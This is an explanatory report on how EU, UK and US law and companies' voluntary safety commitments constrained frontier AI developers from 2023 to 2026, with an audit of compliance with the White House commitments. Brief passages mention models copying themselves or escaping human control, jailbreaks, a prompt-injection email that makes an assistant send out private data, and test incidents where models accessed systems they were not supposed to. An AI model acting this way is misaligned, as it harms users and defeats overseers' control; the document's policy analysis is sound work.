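In the European Union the strongest available tool was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person. Text collected from the web is full of such information, so the regulation applies to the training of a language model as well as to conversations with it. Each member state has its own data protection authority, which can restrict or ban a company's use of personal data.

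On March 30, 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency procedure to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the Italian news agency AGI, described the order as effective immediately. It also mentioned the March 20 data leak, which the FTC asked about that summer.

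DataGuidance's *Italy* lists five articles of the GDPR that the Garante believed OpenAI had violated. In plain terms, the Garante had four complaints:

- OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data.
- It had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.
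- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. It had good reason to, since GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the authority's announcement of April 11, set the conditions for the service's return and gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet the main ones. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for that use instead of its contract with users. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased. It also had to ask users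 their age, submit a plan for proper age checks and run a publicity campaign. OpenAI met enough of the conditions to restore the service on April 28. The investigation continued until November 2024, when the authority repeated the complaints about accuracy and age checks in its final decision (Garante Privacy (2024)) and fined the company €15 million. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

In 2023, a European authority could quickly block public access to a frontier model or delay its launch. Google postponed the European release of Bard in June after Ireland's data protection authority complained that it had received too little information about privacy. Google released the chatbot there in July.

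But none of the Italian conditions concerned the model's capabilities. Even if GPT-4 had been able to guide a novice through making a virus, OpenAI could have met all the conditions and brought the same model back. A regulator worried about such a model might have found a privacy violation to act on, since almost any model trained on web text gives some grounds for complaint. That would have been a weak basis for a safety decision, because the developer could have had the ban lifted by fixing the privacy problem. The order also applied only to the data of people in Italy, so OpenAI could continue to train models in the United States and offer them everywhere else.

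### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it fitted this scheme badly. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states therefore added separate rules for such models. Companies and some governments lobbied hard over these rules. The negotiators reached a political agreement on the whole act on the night of December 8, 2023, but it did not bind any developer that year.

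The act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. All developers that offer such models in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

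Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are too rough to show which side of this threshold it was on. The act deals with this problem by requiring the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The Commission may need both options because the number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. There were more than 30 by May 2026, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site.

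The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

1. test the model by current methods, including red-teaming;
2. assess and reduce risks on the scale of the whole Union;
3. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
4. protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

These duties cover catastrophic risk. The act's preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use the code to demonstrate compliance and must send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks around the time of its release.

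The duties began to apply in stages:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force, with most duties postponed |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 |
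| August 2, 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The last two dates come from an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline for high-risk uses, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment did not change the timetable for frontier models, although it is often described as a delay of the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement and added new prohibitions. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says these prohibitions have applied since December 2, 2026.

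Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

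Even now, a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a training run, although it may know that one is under way. If an American company trains a model and uses it only in its own American laboratories, the act hardly applies. The Commission can withdraw a model from sale in Europe but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

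None of these powers existed in 2023. GPT-4 would not have to meet the act's requirements until August 2027, more than four years after its release, and only if OpenAI still offered it then.

### The United Kingdom

The UK government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on March 29, the same week as the pause letter. It proposed no AI law and no AI regulator (Inside Privacy, *UK Government adopts a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*). Existing regulators would instead apply five principles within their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the means to contest a decision and obtain redress (Macfarlanes, *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?*).

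The principles had no legal force. The government said it might later require regulators to take them into account, according to the law firm Wiggin, but it set no date. Another law firm, Walker Morris (2023), reported that some regulators had already warned that they lacked the legal authority to apply the principles.

The government took this approach mainly because it thought a new regulator would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing ones. This is a good argument where the harm depends on how AI is used. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, knows more about unfair lending than a new AI agency would, whether or not the lender uses a chatbot. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, because that danger does not fall within any one sector and begins with the developer. In 2023 no British regulator was responsible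 for supervising the training of such models.

In Britain, data protection law was again the nearest thing to a power to stop an AI system. Britain had kept the substance of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the Information Commissioner could in principle have issued an order like Italy's. In October 2023 the commissioner threatened to stop Snap, the company behind Snapchat, from offering a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology until it had properly assessed the privacy risks. Snap revised its assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in 2024.

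In July 2024 the UK's new government promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. Witnesses later told Parliament's human rights committee that the consultation on the planned bill was running late, and that its scope, which the government described as "tomorrow's models, not today's", would probably be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT (UK Parliament). By June 2026 there was still no bill. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Labour peer Lord Watson complained that ministers had replaced the promise with regulation "at the point of use", although the most serious risks arise during development. Lord Young, a Conservative, replied that Anthropic had voluntarily submitted its Mythos model to the government's AI Security Institute, which he took as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to be safe. This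 example supports his argument only for Anthropic. Watson was worried about less careful companies, and the institute has no legal power to make them cooperate.

Ministers have since turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy companies. In August 2026 the government proposed a power to order such companies to stop using a particular technology supplier on national security grounds (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The following month, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also considering a power to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’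 with national security*).

In October the government announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would consider using the bill to protect essential services against AI systems that evade human oversight. An amendment followed on October 19, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later rules. Smith's critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), read it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Even on Smith's reading, the government would reach a developer through the energy companies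 or data centres that rely on its model, so a model that no essential service used would apparently remain outside the law, however dangerous it was.

The bill had not become law when Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the government's position on November 30, 2026. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents and let independent experts check their work. Britain will seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. For now, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing.

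In September, a parliamentary committee on human rights called for a comprehensive AI law. The government responded on November 20 by stressing the role of existing regulators, much as the 2023 white paper had. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wanted common international principles before a British AI bill, and that the government had no timetable for the bill. Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at a summit in November 2027, but has accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner.

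## Voluntary commitments and how far companies kept them

In 2023, companies promised far more about dangerous capabilities than any law required. They promised to test new models for help with biological weapons, to guard model weights against theft and to let governments examine models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to stop work on a model that became too dangerous for their safeguards. Almost none of these promises came with an outside check or a penalty for breaking them, so their value depended on how specific they were and how willing the companies were to keep them.

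### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the published text, the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), they would:

1. red-team new models, using their own staff and outside experts, for risks that include biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and self-replication;
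2. work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments, through a common forum;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other marks for AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limitations and the safety tests;
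7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises on red-teaming, information sharing, weight security and public reports bear most directly on catastrophic risk. But none of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. Although the preamble mentions a duty to make sure products are safe before release, the commitments set no safety standard. A company could discover that its model helped novices make a pathogen, describe the tests in a report and release the model anyway.

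The promises about particular models also covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier, so these promises excluded every model already on the market, including Llama 2, which Meta had released three days earlier.

This limit exempted companies that were slightly behind the leader. In November 2023, Inflection announced Inflection-2, one of the four largest models of the year, and called it the second most capable language model in the world. By that description, the model was not ahead of the frontier, so Inflection had not promised to red-team it. The text also included no test for "more powerful", the same omission Mitchell had criticized in the pause letter.

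Eight more companies joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the September text changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, so it also applied to new models from companies behind the leader.

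The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action." The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, and President Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order did not cancel the commitments, so they arguably still apply.

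The White House appointed nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the commitments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that the law against deception could still apply to a broken promise. A case would be easiest to make if a company claimed to have run tests it never ran. It would be very hard to make over a promise to "work toward" sharing information, since almost any meeting with a competitor would count as keeping it. The FTC brought no such case in 2023 or 2024.

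### Guidance from NIST, the industry and the G7

NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework six months before the July announcement, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) pointed out. The framework is a guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The organisation first decides who is responsible for risks, then works out who could be harmed and how, measures those risks and acts on the most serious. NIST let each organisation decide how much risk was acceptable. Companies had not promised to follow the guide, and nobody checked whether they did.

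On July 26, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. They promised to support safety research, agree on good practice and share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum gave its members the shared channel they had just promised the White House, and it has since published technical reports on how to write and apply safety frameworks. But it had only the authority over its members that they gave it.

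The G7 group of large democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order. Its 11 points resemble the White House commitments, with more on managing risks throughout a model's life. Wang and colleagues observed that companies did not sign the code as they had signed national commitments, so it is hard to say any company could break it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, began collecting voluntary self-reports on compliance in 2025, and about 20 organisations submitted them in the first round.

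### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2, and a model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on its own.

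Each level required safeguards, including security for the weights and limits on deployment. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities at least every three months, and each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or keep the model from customers until they were.

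OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. The company would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would repeat the tests whenever effective compute doubled. The decision depended on the rating after safeguards:

| Highest rating in any area, with safeguards | What OpenAI could do |
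|---|---|
| Low or medium | Release the model |
| High | Continue developing it, but not release it |
| Critical | Stop developing it |

These policies filled the largest gap in the White House commitments, because each company named conditions under which it would hold back a model. Employees, journalists and customers could compare the company's conduct with a written rule. However, each company chose its own thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the rule. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advised the leadership, which made the decisions, and the board could overturn them. At Anthropic, the board had to approve changes to the policy.

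In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed an early breach of its own policy. It had completed one set of tests three days late and had fallen short on a few other points, which it considered low-risk. The disclosure is to the company's credit, and outsiders probably would not have discovered the delay without it. The only consequence was that Anthropic revised the policy.

OpenAI made another promise in July 2023 that was much easier to measure. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which would spend four years working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. The public had to rely on leaks to learn whether OpenAI had kept the promise, even though it included a specific number.

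### Bletchley and early access for governments

The British government held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The resulting Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. The signatories, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on research, but the declaration placed no duties on companies.

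On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, reached an understanding with leading developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Governments would help test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute to do such tests. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to models.

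The agreement did not specify how long before release the institute would receive a model, or what kind of access it would have. Both strongly affect what testers can learn. Testers who receive a finished chatbot a few days before launch can try to get dangerous answers from it. With more time, and access to a version without safeguards, they can find out what the model could do if someone removed its protections.

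In April 2024 Politico reported that only one of four leading developers, Google DeepMind, had given the institute any access before a release. This was less than six months after the summit, and the other companies could fairly say that they had agreed to a principle without a timetable. But the institute could not require access, and the public could not tell whether those companies were refusing it or just slow to provide it.

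Access improved later that year. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government in 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

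The British institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, has become a real check on what some developers know about their models, but it still has no power to delay a release. MeriTalk reported that governments at the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", so a shared legal duty to submit models for testing does not seem close.

### An audit of the White House commitments

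The most thorough check on the 2023 promises came from outside government. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the text. For example, they asked whether a company had cybersecurity practices for its model weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to the weights to employees who needed it.

Scoring the 16 companies, including Apple, required 480 judgments. Two researchers made all of them independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. For indicators about a specific model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

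| Company | Share of indicators met | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | 80% | July 2023 |
| Google | 77% | July 2023 |
| Microsoft | 73% | July 2023 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each | July 2023 |
| IBM | 53% | September 2023 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each | September 2023 |
| Cohere | 43% | September 2023 |
| Inflection | 37% | July 2023 |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | September 2023 |
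| Apple | 13% | July 2024 |

The mean score was 53%. The paper gives 37% for Adobe, but its published averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators. The five it missed included reporting its model's limitations and having a programme to detect insider threats.

Weight security had the lowest score of any commitment, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Google and Amazon each met one. The total is 8 points out of a possible 48, which matches the 17% in the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, which does not match the individual scores.

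Some of the zeros mean little, because companies such as Palantir and Salesforce mostly build on other companies' models and have few valuable weights to steal. Meta's zero is harder to excuse because, although the company publishes many of its models, the promise covered weights it had not yet released.

The results for red-teaming and contact with governments are the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed kinds of danger. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum, but only seven could show that their forum dealt with information on risks.

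The audit is limited because it treats a lack of public evidence as a failure to comply. If a company guarded its weights well but told nobody, it scored zero. The companies had promised to publish reports on new models but no other evidence of compliance, and they had good reason to be discreet about security.

Wang and colleagues defended their approach by arguing that the promises were public and prominent, and that the companies had said they supported transparency. A company could also raise its score by publishing more. On weight security, at least one company had met each of the three indicators with public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making their weights easier to steal.

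This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a company that disclosed nothing has not necessarily broken its commitment. The 53% is best read as the share of the commitments that the public could confirm. True compliance may be higher, though the score is also inflated in places. Half of the companies built no audio or image models, yet they received points for watermarking because they had nothing to mark. The average for watermarking was 92%, the highest of the eight commitments. Companies also received credit for any constructive step, even if they did something else that worked against the same commitment.

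A high score also does not show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had red-teamed GPT-4 months before it promised the White House that it would red-team later models. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest, and companies that signed in July averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the July signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. Measuring the commitments' effect would require knowing what each company would have done without them, so the researchers recommended that companies publish, within six months of a promise, what they had changed because of it.

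Two journalistic reviews at the first anniversary found mixed results. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories for their own accounts in 2024 and found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report problems. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly.

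Stein-Perlman gave the example of schemes that reward people for finding weaknesses. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had one, but they excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was worded loosely enough to allow this. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test for self-replication, which the July text listed. Meta told Transformer that it tested instead for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be an early sign of the same danger.

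### Later grades for transparency and safety

Researchers have also graded companies against standards that the researchers set themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. In October 2023, the average for 10 developers was 37 out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how people used their models after release.

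Part of this fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The addition of new companies cannot explain those drops, though stricter criteria may explain some of them. The average was about as low in 2025 as in 2023, but the criteria were stricter, and there is little sign that voluntary disclosure improved steadily in between.

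The AI Safety Index grades a wider range of conduct. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has a strong view on the subject, but an independent panel does the grading. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* described the July 2026 edition, which graded nine companies on 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta was fourth.

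xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last despite the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out. This is weak evidence against binding law, because the European Commission could not enforce the act's duties on such models until the following month. A grade also measures policies and disclosures, and a company with a poor grade may simply train less dangerous models. But the spread from C+ to F is hard to reconcile with the idea that promises had produced a common standard.

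### How companies revised their frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and Meta published one in February 2025. Publishing a framework, which only two companies had done in 2023, became normal practice.

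The frameworks did change how companies acted. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Two months later OpenAI applied its precautions for high biological risk to its ChatGPT agent. No American law required either company to take these measures.

The promises to stop became weaker over the same period. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, removing persuasion from the dangers it tracked and allowing itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training whenever its safeguards were not ready. Time reported that the new policy called for a delay only if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe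 was significant. The company thought that stopping would help nobody if others continued.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Some revisions were improvements, because companies had learned from a few years of testing and the rules of 2023 contained guesses that turned out to be wrong or unworkable. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, left the higher safety levels undefined. Unchangeable rules would probably have been worse. But Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed the promise to hold back as it was becoming harder to keep, and both gave competitors' behaviour as a reason. That is good evidence that a company's own framework is least reliable when following it would mean falling behind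 competitors.

Companies do still hold models back. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Under a voluntary framework, nobody outside the company could have required that decision or prevented OpenAI from reversing it the next day.

### The White House accord of September 2026

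The day after OpenAI's decision, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

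Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes problems.
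3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Much of this repeats promises the companies made in 2023 to look for biological and cyber dangers, use outside experts and share good practice. Rugaber and colleagues at the Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

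The accord adds a chain of responsibility inside each company. Outside experts tested models in 2023, whereas the new auditors are supposed to test whether the company's controls work, and its directors have to learn the result. The monitoring also covers training, when a model can already cause harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test accessed systems they were not supposed to.

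The accord seems to offer the public less information than the earlier commitments did. In 2023 the companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publication. An outside researcher trying to repeat the audit of the 2023 commitments would have even less information.

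Trump's accord also sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The Biden administration wrote in 2023 that reducing the risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In the new text, the White House says only that it may make sense, over time, to turn the steps into law.

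The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3 the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the six companies. The companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

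Because the promise has dates, it should be clear by February which companies have hired an auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the audits are any good. The companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them, and researchers have tested this arrangement in other industries. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind and so has an interest in strict rules for them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) called the unanswered question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole.

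The government's voluntary review of frontier models has a similar problem. In August 2026 the White House and leading companies agreed on a framework for the review but kept it private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish the framework.

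### The constraints of 2023 side by side

The table sets the promises beside the laws that applied to developers in 2023.

| Constraint | Binding? | In force in 2023? | Enforcer | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Yes | Yes | FTC | Only by proving unfairness or deception |
| US negligence and product liability law | Yes | Yes | Courts, when injured people sue | Hardly any; mainly damages afterwards |
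| US chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Commerce Department | None |
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Yes | No, from January 2024 | Commerce Department | None |
| China's deep-synthesis and generative AI rules | Yes | Yes, from January and August | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Yes, for services to the public |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | National data protection authorities | Yes, on privacy grounds |
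| EU AI Act | Yes, once in force | No, political agreement only | European Commission, from August 2026 | None in 2023 |
| UK data protection law | Yes | Yes | Information Commissioner | Yes, on privacy grounds |
| UK white paper principles | No | Published in March | Existing regulators, with no new powers | None |
| NIST risk framework | No | Published in January | Nobody | None |
| White House commitments | No | Yes, from July, for new models more powerful than those on the market | Nobody, though the FTC could pursue deception | None |
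| Frontier Model Forum | No | Yes, from July | Its members | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Yes, from September | Anthropic | Only Anthropic's own |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Trial version from December 18 | OpenAI | Only OpenAI's own |
| G7 code of conduct | No | Published on October 30 | Nobody | None |
| Bletchley testing agreement | No | Yes, from November, for future models | Nobody; government institutes test if given access | None |

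## Theory: why developers left to themselves may underinvest in safety

Weak rules are dangerous only if developers would do too little about safety without stronger ones. Nobody has measured that shortfall directly. The argument that it exists is mostly economic. A catastrophe would mainly harm people outside the company that caused it, and a company that slows down to prevent one may lose to a rival that keeps going.

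### Why frontier models are hard to govern

Anderljung and colleagues made the best-known early case for regulating frontier models separately from other software. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with these models.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Some skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes improved abruptly as developers added training compute, though researchers dispute how real this effect is. Other abilities are found only after release, as when users discovered that models solved harder problems if told to reason step by step. A test on release day can therefore miss things that people will get the model to do a year later.

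Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. People keep finding new jailbreaks, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the user's private data. The developer must also guard against abilities it may not know the model has.

Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though their version was weaker. A thief could also spread a model that its developer had not yet released.

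If this is right, sector regulators like Britain's cannot do the job alone, because none of them can supervise a criminal who has downloaded the weights. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulation to start during training, and proposed three building blocks:

1. **Standards.** Experts, companies and consumer representatives would write safety standards and keep revising them. The initial set would have developers test for dangerous abilities, bring in outside experts, let the assessed risk decide how they release a model, and test again afterwards.
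2. **Visibility.** Regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. **Compliance.** The options ran from voluntary certification, through fines, to licences.

A licence could cover only the release of a model, as with new medicines, or also its training, much as the United States requires special certification for experimental aircraft. But the group thought licences were justified only for the most dangerous activities, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that hasty rules might hold back safety research, strengthen the largest companies, or fall under those companies' influence if officials lacked expertise. So even in this leading proposal for frontier regulation, the group did not claim that GPT-4 should have needed a licence. They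 thought the work for 2023 was to develop standards and find out what companies were doing.

They also judged that self-regulation would probably be insufficient. The three features alone do not show this, because a technology can be hard to control even when its makers have strong reasons to control it. The argument also depends on the makers' incentives.

### External costs

Suppose that a $500 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. Society's expected gain is

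0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

so the safeguard is worth twice its price. Now suppose that the developer is worth $100 billion. The most its owners can lose is the whole company, so their expected gain is at most

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

and buying the safeguard would leave them $400 million worse off. A board that looks only at shareholders' interests declines, even if it understands the risk perfectly.

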